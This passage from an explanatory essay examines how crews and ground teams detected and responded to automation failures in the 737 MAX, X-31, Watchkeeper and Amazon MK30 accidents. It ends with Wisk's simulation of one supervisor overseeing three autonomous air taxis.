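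Even so, the captain kept control of the aircraft by countering MCAS with nose-up trim. KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations between the second flap retraction and the handover to the first officer. The captain did not tell the first officer how much trimming was needed to keep control. In the 50 seconds after the handover, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of about 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. The force needed to hold the nose up rose to 103 pounds, more than the first officer could overcome, and the aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

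### The crew that stopped the trim

The same aircraft had the same fault the previous evening, when it flew from Denpasar to Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 043 and landed safely. Its control column shook for about 96 minutes. The captain handed control to the first officer, then compared both pilots' displays with a standby instrument and concluded that the captain's own display was wrong.

After three automatic trim movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain saw that the stabilizer was moving by itself and treated the problem as a *runaway stabilizer*, a fault for which 737 pilots memorize a procedure. Moving the cutout switches stopped the trim. The captain later switched the motor back on, saw the nose-down trim return almost immediately, and switched it off again for the rest of the flight. This was in effect a test that confirmed the source of the trouble,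 and the Jakarta crew never did a similar one.

Flight 043 is good evidence that a crew could recover without knowing about MCAS, but its crew had advantages that the crew of Flight 610 lacked. Before departure, an engineer had told the captain about earlier instrument problems and the replacement of the left angle-of-attack sensor. While the captain was reaching for the checklists, a third pilot traveling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving.

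The captain still did not fully understand what had happened, writing in a company report that the trim system had run "to the wrong direction" and blaming a difference in speed readings. The maintenance log listed the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking column, the runaway trim or the use of the cutout switches. The mechanics in Jakarta therefore worked on the airspeed and altitude faults and returned the aircraft to service with the faulty sensor still in place. KNKT found no sign that the next crew discussed even the problems in the log.

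### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack reading had jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's control column shook and the instruments gave conflicting readings, as on the Lion Air flights.

The Ethiopian pilots had more information, because the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual on November 7, 2018. It described the effects of a false angle reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them there. After two automatic trim movements, the pilots discussed the switches and evidently used them.

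But the captain had only partly reversed the first movement, so the aircraft was still out of trim when the motor stopped. The pilots had to keep pulling to hold it level, and according to the preliminary Ethiopian findings, trimming by hand did not work. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs, which indicates that somebody had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the aircraft dived.

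These pilots got further through detection, diagnosis and response than the crew of Lion Air 610. They identified the right procedure within two activations, but by then the first activation had left the aircraft in a condition that made the procedure hard to complete.

### The three-second assumption

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would notice unwanted trim and counter it. KNKT found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that crews would respond to any change in flight condition within three seconds.

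The FAA guidance on automatic flight control that KNKT cites uses the three-second figure more narrowly. A pilot testing a failure during climb, cruise or descent should wait at least three seconds after recognizing it before starting to recover, and recognition should normally take at least one second. The figure is a minimum delay that the aircraft must tolerate, not a measurement of how long surprised crews need to understand an unfamiliar fault.

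KNKT and the NTSB give enough detail to compare Boeing's assumptions with the two Lion Air flights.

| Step | Boeing's assumption | Flight 043 | Flight 610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull back on the column | Within 3 seconds | 2 to 3 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| Start to trim the nose up | Promptly | About 10 seconds | 10 seconds the first time, 8 the second |
| Recognize a runaway stabilizer | Readily | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Never |

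Both crews met the three-second assumption in the narrowest sense, because they pulled back quickly, as almost any pilot would when the nose drops. But pulling on the column did not stop MCAS, and KNKT points out that the pilots, who had never heard of the software, were reacting to a heavier column. Boeing had expected them to then trim away all the force on the column each time. They did so inconsistently, and whenever they trimmed too little, they had more force to hold.

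Boeing also assumed that the crew could rely on the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer. KNKT judged this assumption inappropriate. Pilots moving to the MAX did not practice the procedure again, and no cockpit indication connected it with what they were experiencing.

On these assumptions, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below catastrophic. That rating exempted Boeing from two detailed analyses. One of them would have traced the effects of each possible failure and could have revealed that MCAS depended on a single sensor. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected the crew would trim each one out. KNKT also found that the simulator tests never moved the stabilizer through the full 2.5 degrees.

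Under the earlier calculation from the FAA's frequency scale, crews whose action turns a catastrophic failure into a "major" one may fail no more than once in 10,000 occurrences. The NTSB compared three flights with a false angle reading, and two of them crashed. If crews failed only once in 10,000 times, independently of one another, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would be about 3 in 100 million. Three flights are enough to rule out a failure rate that low, though far too few to establish the true rate.

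### What the NTSB found in 2019

The NTSB published its report on these assumptions in September 2019, while the accident investigations were continuing. The NTSB was concerned that the same process was still used for other aircraft. Its chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said investigators had found "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced.

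Its main criticism was of Boeing's simulator tests, which reproduced an MCAS failure by moving the stabilizer at the right speed for the right length of time. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause such a failure, so these pilots did not get the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude messages that the accident crews had to interpret along with the nose-down trim.

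The airline simulator experiments described earlier found a similar difference between familiar and disguised emergencies. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

Pilots had struggled with competing alerts before the MAX. The NTSB compared the MAX accidents with Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators had found that its successive failure messages did not help the crew connect the blocked airspeed probes with the right procedure. The FAA and industry had warned in a joint 2002 study that nobody had a method for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but found that certification did not routinely require them.

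It made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing should reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and makers of other airliners should do the same wherever they had assumed the crew would act immediately and correctly. The FAA should inform foreign regulators, develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. It should also set design standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts appear together, and then require such systems on airliners.

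### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

Boeing changed MCAS so that it depends much less on the crew diagnosing a fault quickly. In a statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing said MCAS would operate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false angle, and would never move the stabilizer so far that pilots could not counteract it with the control column. The FAA approved the new design in November 2020, together with changes to pilot training.

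Congress also changed the law in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* lists the main new requirements. The FAA must review and update its rules and guidance on human factors in the cockpit, and work with other countries on how certification takes account of pilot training. Manufacturers must set up formal, company-wide systems for managing safety risks.

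The revised system safety rule of 2024 mainly addresses other problems, such as hidden failures that become dangerous when combined with a second failure. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none of them among the seven from 2019. One of the four is relevant, a 2014 recommendation that the FAA make sure manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments. The FAA addressed it in the accompanying guidance, which still allows manufacturers to count on the crew under the conditions described earlier.

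A separate rule, quoted by the NTSB and already in force before the accidents, requires alerts to be easy to detect and understand under all foreseeable operating conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". Designers were therefore already required to account for situations like the one the Lion Air crew faced. A more important gap was the lack of an agreed way to test whether a design met the requirement.

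A GAMA working group reviewed the recommendations that followed the MAX accidents (GAMA, 2023). It sorted them into twelve topics, including assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots for tests, and made 15 recommendations of its own. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah (2025) argue that the standards have not kept up with the operator's new role of intervening when automation fails.

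In August 2026, the FAA was seeking comments on a draft to replace its 15-year-old guidance on cockpit controls. According to AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026), the draft covers touchscreens, speech recognition, switches and knobs. Better controls may help a pilot respond to a failure, but they will not show which failure has occurred.

Better tests help only if the people running them are free to report a bad result. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

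### Would better airmanship have been enough?

Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, asked in Fortune (2018) why one Lion Air crew coped when the next did not. Some pilots and investigators attribute much of the difference to skill and training. Albright thinks Boeing mishandled the design, the FAA mishandled the certification and the pilots mishandled the airplane, and urges pilots to keep up their basic flying skills.

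KNKT's findings give this view some support. The Lion Air first officer could not recall the steps for unreliable airspeed that pilots are meant to memorize, and he took minutes to find a checklist shown on the cover of the handbook. Training records had already noted difficulty with aircraft handling and with identifying the right checklist. The captain controlled the aircraft for more than eight minutes after the first automatic trim movement, so another pilot who trimmed in the same way could have kept control, at least for a time.

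The argument is stronger for the Ethiopian flight, because operators had received a warning and a procedure. NTSB investigators objected to an Ethiopian finding about the lack of MCAS documentation, noting that Boeing had informed all MAX operators four months earlier. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB investigators told their Ethiopian counterparts that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. French investigators also thought that the final report neglected the crew's actions, although Flightradar24 notes that both agencies agreed about MCAS's role. The Ethiopian investigators, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, named the repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause and called the system's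 activation "unrecoverable".

In its 2019 report, the NTSB responded to the broader argument by saying that design, training and experience all affect whether a person recognizes a failure and acts correctly, so designers should limit the harm that any human error can do. The agency could therefore hold both that the Ethiopian crew might have saved the aircraft and that Boeing should not have relied on them to do so. A safety assessment has to cover all the pilots who will fly the aircraft, including those who are tired, newly qualified or weak at finding checklists. Boeing also assumed that countering a failure would not take exceptional skill.

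Training would certainly have helped, and the Ethiopian crew's quick use of the cutout switches suggests that the new information did. But before the Lion Air crash, the manuals did not mention MCAS, so an airline would have had no reason to train its crews for a false activation.

### Detection at Amsterdam, diagnosis on the MAX

The Turkish Airlines accident is mainly evidence about detection. The three pilots had readable signs of a simple problem, low airspeed, and they all knew how to correct it. They needed something to draw their attention to the airspeed while they still had enough height to recover. An earlier alert would have done that, even without any information about the radio altimeter.

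The crew of Lion Air 610 knew something was wrong from the first seconds of flight, so more alerts would not necessarily have helped them. The shaking column and disagreeing instruments were real effects of the false sensor, but they led the pilots toward the airspeed checklist and away from the stabilizer. These pilots needed fewer competing messages, or a message that pointed to the cause. On Flight 043 the captain found the right procedure without identifying the false sensor, so an incomplete diagnosis can be enough if it leads the crew to an action that works.

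The same difference matters when designing an alarm for automation that is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. A general warning that something is wrong would help a crew like the one at Amsterdam, but it could leave other pilots alert but unsure what to do, like the Lion Air crew. The successful crew of Flight 043 needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize the problem, nearly twice as long as the time from the false reading to the stall warning at Amsterdam and about 20 times as long as the aircraft in the runway-steering example takes to reach the edge.

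## Ground teams: the X-31 research aircraft and the British Army's Watchkeeper drone

A ground team avoids most of the pressures that the 737 MAX pilots faced. Its members sit at desks, read the measurements that the aircraft transmits (*telemetry*), and can share the work among more people than fit in a cockpit. But they can't feel the aircraft move or hear its engine, they see outside only through cameras, and much of their information comes from the same sensors that feed the automation. NASA lost an X-31 research aircraft in 1995 while a control room team was watching it, and the British Army's Watchkeeper program lost five drones between 2014 and 2018.

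### An airspeed probe without a heater

The X-31 was an experimental American and German jet for testing extreme maneuvers. It carried a pilot, and engineers followed each flight from a control room at NASA's Dryden center, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. *X-31's loss*, an article by Levine in the center's newspaper, describes the accident of January 19, 1995. A 43-minute flight was nearly over when ice began to form on the probe that measured airspeed. The flight-control computers received a false airspeed and adjusted the controls for slower flight. The aircraft swung uncontrollably about all its axes and pitched up until it was at right angles to the airflow. The pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, ejected before it crashed.

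An airspeed probe faces forward and measures the pressure of the oncoming air. A computer subtracts the pressure of the surrounding still air and works out the speed from the difference. If ice seals the probe, the first pressure stays fixed, while the second rises as the aircraft descends. The computed speed then falls even if the real speed does not. For a small descent at constant speed, with a completely sealed probe, the error is roughly:

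computed speed² = real speed² − 2 × g × height lost

An aircraft flying at 100 meters per second that descended 300 meters would appear to be flying at only 64. The force on a control surface grows with the square of the speed, so the computer has to move the surface further at low speed. A movement suited to 64 meters per second would produce about 2.4 times the intended force at 100, and the computer would keep overcorrecting. These are not the X-31's actual figures, but they show how a false airspeed can make an aircraft with no other fault uncontrollable.

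The X-31's original probe had a heater, but its replacement, a Kiel probe, did not. Engineers had not considered the lack of a heater a safety risk. Mission rules kept the aircraft out of cloud and precipitation but did not separately forbid flight in icing conditions, although simulations had shown that an iced probe could lead to loss of control. Wind-tunnel tests revealed only after the accident that the new probe iced up more easily than the old one.

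The aircraft's flight record supported the rules less strongly than it seemed to. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 24-07* reports that the unheated probe had been on the aircraft for 20 months and more than 300 flights, but 300 flights without an accident are statistically compatible with a risk as high as one in 100 per flight.

### Who knew what

Lang noticed that his readings were abnormal and told the control room he was switching on the probe heat. Heat is the right treatment for ice, so he had probably guessed the cause. Shortly afterward, while setting the controls for landing, he said he was leaving the heat on. The ground controller told him that the switch did not work only after this second call. Until then, Lang had good reason to think he was dealing with the problem. Levine gives no clock times for the exchange.

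Nobody had labeled the switch as inoperative, and most of the test team did not know it was, according to NASA slides on the accident. Engineers had circulated a notice about the new probe, but nobody had checked that everyone read and understood it. Brad Neal, the engineer who installed the probe, did not find the missing heater odd because research versions of an older jet, the F-104, had flown without one.

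Some people in the control room had seen that the airspeed did not fit the altitude, but they did not understand what it meant and did not tell the whole room. The chief engineer, John Bosworth, could not make out Lang's call about the heat because of static on his line. Dana Purifoy, who was flying a chase plane to observe the X-31, could hear the control room but not Lang.

The control room could not use its monitors to check Lang's airspeed reading, because they showed data from the same iced probe as his instruments. Bosworth explained that the aircraft had backup electronics for its air data but no mechanical backup. The chase plane may have been the best independent source, because it had its own airspeed indicator. Comparing the two speeds over the radio could have exposed the error, but Purifoy had heard only half the conversation.

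Lang could also have selected a different control mode, which Bosworth said might have saved the aircraft, but nobody suggested it. Bosworth regretted not calling for a "stand-by", a pause in which everyone says clearly what is going on.

Adding people to a team helps most when any one of them can catch the problem alone. Suppose four people each succeed 80 percent of the time, independently. If one success is enough, the team fails about once in 600 attempts. If instead each person holds one of four necessary facts and passes it on 80 percent of the time, the team gets all four facts only 41 percent of the time. The X-31 team was closer to the second case, because somebody had to connect the strange airspeed, Lang's suspicion of ice, the dead switch and the alternative control mode, and no single person knew all four.

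NASA's slides also list complacency in the control room and reliance on the flight-control system's own warnings. The center's former director, Ken Szalai, concluded that control-room staff need to rehearse failures together, because an unprepared team is unlikely to sort one out in a few seconds. The accident board recommended procedures for notifying every team member of changes to the aircraft.

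### How Watchkeeper detected a landing

Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of nearly 11 meters, which the British Army bought from Thales. A pilot, a payload operator (who works the cameras and radar) and a captain operate it from a container on the ground. They send commands to a computer on the aircraft, which moves the control surfaces, and they cannot fly it by hand. By 2019, crashes had destroyed five of the 54 aircraft, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*.

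The drone also lands by itself, so its computer has to detect when it has touched the ground. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), an official investigation of one of the crashes, explains how. An earlier drone had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear. Thales dropped this for Watchkeeper, partly because rough landing strips could damage it, and used software instead. When two laser altimeters under the aircraft read less than 1 meter, the software began to look for the motion of a touchdown:

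acceleration term − pitch rate > 7

The acceleration term is measured in meters per second squared and the pitch rate in degrees per second, where nose-down rotation is negative. In a normal landing, the main wheels hit the ground with a jolt and the nose then drops onto the front wheel. But a fast enough nose-down movement could pass the test without any jolt. If the acceleration term were −4 and the nose were dropping at 12 degrees per second, the result would be −4 + 12 = 8, and the software would register a touchdown.

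The designers had assumed that a low laser reading and this kind of motion would occur together only on a runway. That assumption failed on October 16, 2014, when a gust produced the motion as a civilian crew was landing Watchkeeper WK031 near Aberporth in Wales. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* reports that the system registered a landing during the final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground.

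In February 2015, the military regulator issued safety advice about the software. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) later found that the team managing Watchkeeper for the Ministry of Defence had treated the advice as a question of capability rather than safety, and had thought the same weather was unlikely to recur. Thales suggested changes, including a physical sensor on the wheels, but the work stalled, and a false touchdown, by then a known problem, destroyed a second aircraft.

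### One minute at Boscombe Down

On November 2, 2015, an Army crew was bringing WK006 back to Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England, in fog and very low cloud. On the first two approaches, the beams from both laser altimeters reflected off cloud just below the aircraft, and the altimeters read less than 1 meter when the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. Each time, the software waited for a landing roll, detected none, and abandoned the approach. The crew saw the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". On the second approach they also briefly saw "Air Jump", which meant the software had registered a touchdown followed by a bounce.

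Before the third landing attempt, the crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorized the flight and selected *Master Override*, which stops the computer from abandoning a landing. The table is based on the inquiry's record of that attempt.

| Seconds before impact | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 62.0 | 362 feet | Both laser altimeters read less than 1 meter |
| 60.8 | | The software registers a touchdown and then a bounce |
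| 59.2 | | The timeout caution appears, but the override prevents an automatic abort |
| 58.5 | 325 feet | The software records the aircraft as on the ground |
| 22.5 | 136 feet | The software rejects both laser altimeters because of their inconsistent readings |
| 1.5 | About 23 feet | The tail surfaces push the nose down, as they should after a landing |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft hits the runway at an angle of 35 degrees |

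The software had stopped using the laser altimeters more than 20 seconds before the crash, but it did not cancel the landing status it had derived from them. It also had not compared their first readings with the height from satellite navigation or air pressure. The altimeters' manufacturer gave their effective range as 1 to 50 meters, but the software started using them at about 110 meters.

The crew had about a minute to act, much longer than the pilot in the runway-steering example. They could have cleared the false landing status by pressing the manual abort key at almost any time before the nose dropped, because Master Override did not disable that key and any abort reset the status to "in air".

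The crew also had a clue on the screen, because "Air Jump" meant that the aircraft had bounced off the runway, which was 300 feet below it. But they could recognize the clue only if they knew how the software used the term, and the aircraft's documents contained little information about the landing phase. The investigators could read the full specification only under the companies' supervision. After months of work, they still did not understand the software well enough to say whether other conditions could trigger a false landing, so it would be unreasonable to expect a crew to work out the problem in a minute.

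The crew knew there was cloud below the aircraft. The procedure for low cloud was to switch off one protection in advance, because reflections from cloud were known to cause false altimeter readings, which set off spurious warnings that the ground was too close. Nobody had told the crew that the same false readings could also start the landing sequence. The crew recognized the condition without understanding its significance, like a pilot using the day-trained landing system at night.

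### Help that the crew did not use

The crew selected Master Override less than three minutes after the second automatic abort. The inquiry called the choice premature, because they could have kept the aircraft in the air, asked for advice or waited for better weather. At the average rate of fuel use, they had enough for about seven more hours. Sunset was an hour away and they had little practice at landing in the dark, but they were not in an emergency.

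Access to outside help should be a ground team's greatest advantage. People in a control station can telephone the manufacturer or call in a more experienced colleague, and the inquiry noted that crews of the Royal Air Force's Reaper drone routinely sought such advice. The WK006 crew did not seek it. The authorizing officer was in the control station but did not put on a headset, so could not fully discuss the problem with the crew.

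As in the X-31 control room, other people knew facts that the crew needed. Since 2013, Thales had restricted its own Watchkeeper flights near Aberporth when there was cloud at the start of the approach, but it had not told the Army crews or the official responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness. The Army's documents set no limits on cloud or visibility for landing, and one described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft.

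The authority's director general thought such communication failures would have been unlikely with a crewed aircraft. This is an opinion, and makers of crewed aircraft also leave important facts out of manuals, as happened with the 737 MAX. Still, a remote crew has access to more help only if someone has organized it, and the investigators found weak supervision, poor training records and a shortage of qualified people around the crew.

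### False airspeed and engine trouble in 2017

Ice contributed to another Watchkeeper loss on February 3, 2017. UAS Vision's *2017 Watchkeeper Crash Report Published* says that WK042 was testing a new ice detection system when one of its airspeed probes became blocked. The automation put the aircraft into erratic climbs and dives until it stalled and fell into the sea off Wales. Both the X-31 and the Watchkeeper had flight controls that depended on a correct airspeed. The Watchkeeper design had a second probe, which the X-31 lacked, but it did not prevent the loss.

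The software meant to keep the aircraft within safe limits contributed to the failure. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 200762* quotes the inquiry's finding that the response to the false speed included pitching oscillations, protective maneuvers, flying too fast and flying close to a stall. A remote crew watching telemetry would have had to decide whether the aircraft was really changing speed, the probe was wrong, or the protection software was causing the movement. Janes, a defense publisher, quotes a former head of the safety authority who criticized Thales and the ministry for imposing "a disproportionate level of complexity" on Watchkeeper crews.

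Seven weeks later, the crew of WK043 noticed a problem almost immediately after takeoff. According to Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*, they saw abnormal changes in engine speed, took the aircraft out to sea and followed emergency procedures. It crashed into the sea about 20 minutes into the flight. Early detection did not save the aircraft, but moving it away from land reduced the danger to people below, a benefit that a count of lost aircraft leaves out.

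### The engine cut of 2018

The crew of WK050, a Watchkeeper lost on June 13, 2018, intervened when they should have left the automation alone. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted version of its investigation after a freedom of information request. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, which reproduces a BBC story, gives the main findings.

The aircraft touched down beyond its planned landing point and veered to the right. This time the computer did not detect that it had landed. Near the end of the runway, the aircraft automatically abandoned the landing, increased engine power and climbed to try again. The pilot cut the engine at about 40 feet. The aircraft glided across a road and hit a tree about 900 meters beyond the landing point, less than a mile from a school where children were taking part in a sports day.

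The investigators concluded that pressing the engine cut caused the accident. If the crew had done nothing, they wrote, the aircraft "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could have made another approach. The published accounts do not explain what the pilot believed. The long landing and the swerve may have suggested that the aircraft was running off the end of the runway, which would be a good reason to cut the engine. But by the time the pilot acted, the aircraft was climbing normally, and losing power was the main danger.

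Whatever the pilot was thinking, the effect was that of a false alarm: a person treated a working recovery as an emergency. The earlier estimates of how many departures a crew may miss leave out this kind of error. A fuller calculation would be:

accidents from crew errors = accidents from missed departures + accidents from unnecessary interventions

Suppose dangerous departures occur once in 100,000 flights and the crew misses one in 10, causing one accident per million flights. If the same crew also intervenes needlessly once in 100,000 flights, and one in five of those interventions destroys the aircraft, that adds two accidents per million flights. Needless interventions would then cause more accidents than missed departures. The crew would still be worth having if its other interventions prevented nine accidents per million flights, but telling it to intervene at the first doubt could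 make matters worse.

A pilot on board would have felt the acceleration and heard the engine speed up before the climb, and might have recognized a go-around. A remote pilot has to infer this from instruments and camera pictures. The missing cues could plausibly explain what happened with WK050, but the published findings include no test of this. Being on board would not guarantee the right response either, as shown by the professional pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message.

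At Boscombe Down in 2015, the crew had already switched off the automatic abort that would have kept the aircraft flying, and at Aberporth in 2018, the pilot interrupted it. In each case the automation had created the need for the abort, so these cases do not show that crews should simply trust it. The crews needed to know why it was abandoning the landing, and a display that gave the reason in plain words, such as "landing not detected, climbing for another approach", might have helped.

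### What link delay costs

A remote crew sees everything slightly late, and the aircraft receives their commands later still. The time they have left is:

time to act = time from first sign to last chance − time to recognize and decide − link delay in both directions

A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel from an aircraft to a ground station through a satellite in geostationary orbit, roughly 36,000 kilometers up. The reply takes as long, so distance alone adds about half a second to each exchange. Watchkeeper uses a direct link to an antenna on the ground, where distance adds almost no delay. Encoding pictures and checking commands add further delay on both kinds of link.

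In the WK006 crash, 59 seconds passed between the false bounce and the command that pushed the nose down, so a half-second delay would have used less than 1 percent of that time. The aircraft hit the ground only a second and a half after the command. The same delay would have used a third of that interval, and a person who then took one second to recognize the dive would have had no time left to respond. A remote crew can therefore tolerate some delay if it can detect a problem from messages or telemetry, but often cannot if it has to wait for the aircraft to behave strangely near the ground.

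### A rescue at Lydd

People outside the control station can sometimes see what the telemetry does not make clear. In January 2019, a ScanEagle X200 survey drone took off in Queensland with two pilots and two ground crew. Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB, report that one of the ground crew saw it pitch up shortly after launch. The sighting did not prevent a crash, perhaps because there was so little time and height to act. The operator later found debris and grease partly blocking the drone's airspeed system.

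A ground crew did save an aircraft at Lydd Airport in England on December 29, 2020. A Tekever AR5, a twin-engine drone, was circling south of the runway before landing when both engines stopped. *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2*, a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, attributes the shutdown to a probable data error on board. An *external pilot*, who stood outside and could see the aircraft, took control and landed it without damage.

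Unlike the Watchkeeper crews, this crew could see the aircraft directly and fly it by hand. The failure was also sudden and obvious, and it happened close to a runway. The external pilot did not have to find the data error, because an aircraft whose engines have stopped needs to land whatever the cause. If both engines had stopped while the aircraft was out of sight, the pilot could not have taken over by eye.

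## Delivery drones and one supervisor for several aircraft

A team of three operated each Watchkeeper from its ground station. Companies that deliver parcels by drone, or plan to carry passengers without a pilot on board, instead want one person to supervise several aircraft, or several dozen. That person has less time for each aircraft and usually can't fly any of them by hand. Accidents with Amazon's delivery drone show how little time a supervisor can have to notice a problem, and a few simulator experiments have started to test how much one supervisor can take in.

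### Two drones that cut their own power

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off, flies and lands automatically. It rises vertically on six propellers, cruises like an airplane at about 67 miles per hour, and drops its parcel from about 13 feet. On December 16, 2024, at Amazon's test range near Pendleton, Oregon, an MK30 returning from a practice delivery was about to land when it cut power to its propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet.

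Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg story based on NTSB documents, attributes the crashes of two drones to false readings from their lidar, a sensor that measures height with laser pulses. Because of these readings, the software shut down the propellers as if the drones had landed. The story says that a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and that both drones were flying in light rain. DroneDJ (2025), summarizing the same story, says the update made the lidar more sensitive.

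Rain's role in the crashes is in doubt. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and mentions neither rain nor lidar. The accounts agree that the update led to a wrong altitude reading and that the drones then lost power in the air.

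The designers had assumed that a height reading near zero meant the drone was on the ground. Two Watchkeepers were destroyed because of the same assumption, and both designs left out a mechanical switch that earlier models had. Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that pressed in at touchdown, and its software accepted a landing only if at least two of its three sensors agreed. With neither prong pressed in, a false lidar reading would not have been enough. Amazon told Bloomberg it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented an accident. The company said it had found other ways to do the prongs' job, and that it now uses several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause a crash.

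Ignoring air resistance, the time available after the power cut was:

time to fall = √(2 × height ÷ g)

This gives a fall of 3.7 seconds from 217 feet and 3.4 seconds from 183 feet. In that time, a supervisor would have had to notice the fall, understand it and restart the propellers with enough height left for them to slow the drone. No realistic safety argument could depend on a supervisor doing this. Before the power cut, the only likely sign was a wrong height on a screen. People at the range could have seen any rain, but they had no reason to connect it with a software update.

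The four minutes between the crashes were more useful. Anyone at the range could see that a drone had fallen out of the sky, and another drone with the same software might have the same fault. But if the second drone was already flying, canceling takeoffs would not have saved it, because it still had to land using that software.

Amazon suspended commercial deliveries in January 2025 because of a different problem with height readings. After it began flying in the Arizona desert, it found that dust could interfere with the sensors. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

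### A crane on the route

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on delivery flights in Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same construction crane. The times below come from NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the NTSB's factual report on the first collision, and its *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), which covers the second.

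| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| About 6:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area and find no obstructions |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | The construction crew raises the crane |
| 9:47:24 | A drone leaves the delivery center |
| 9:48:08 | It turns east, toward the crane |
| 9:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet from the crane |
| About 9:58 | Another drone hits the crane |

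The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the crane was 197 feet high and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet.

Here the assumption that no obstacle had appeared since the last scan was wrong, because a crane had been standing for about two hours. Amazon's crews scanned twice a day, in the morning and at about midday. If they scanned at 7 and at noon, a crane that went up at a random time between those scans would stand for an average of two and a half hours before the next one.

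In daylight, with calm wind and 10 miles of visibility, a person looking along the route could hardly have missed the crane. But the ground crews had finished their morning scan, and the construction crew had no part in watching the drones' route. A remote supervisor with a forward camera view could have had up to 55 seconds to notice the crane after the drone turned east, though the last 150 feet took about a second and a half at cruising speed. With only a map and telemetry, the supervisor would have seen a drone working normally on its planned path.

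The crane operator noticed first, after feeling something hit the crane, and had stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone struck. If the second drone took as long to reach the crane as the first, it took off about seven minutes after the first stopped transmitting. In that case, a supervisor who held all departures on that route after losing a drone would have prevented the second collision, even without knowing about the crane.

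A similar planning failure damaged a larger uncrewed aircraft, the Pelican Cargo, in March 2026. NTSB Reports (2026) attributes the accident to an inaccurate obstacle height in the mission planning software. The operator had overlooked a tree about 15 feet taller than those around it, and the aircraft's wing hit a tree during the descent. The aircraft had no lidar or similar sensor that could have detected the tree and aborted the landing. As in Arizona, the flight's safety depended on what people had noticed before takeoff.

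### Three air taxis and one supervisor

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary in California, is developing a four-seat air taxi with no cockpit. The company plans to have one person on the ground supervise three aircraft. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that Wisk considers this ratio essential to making the service affordable.

Wisk (2026) announced in July that it had tested the ratio with NASA in a simulation. The simulated aircraft flew between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport in the San Francisco Bay Area on instrument routes, where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Engineers connected Wisk's laboratory to a NASA control tower simulator, and Wisk's supervisors talked to controllers as they would on a real flight. Brinkmann reported in the magazine Aerospace America that the simulations lasted four days and that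 NASA provided the controllers.

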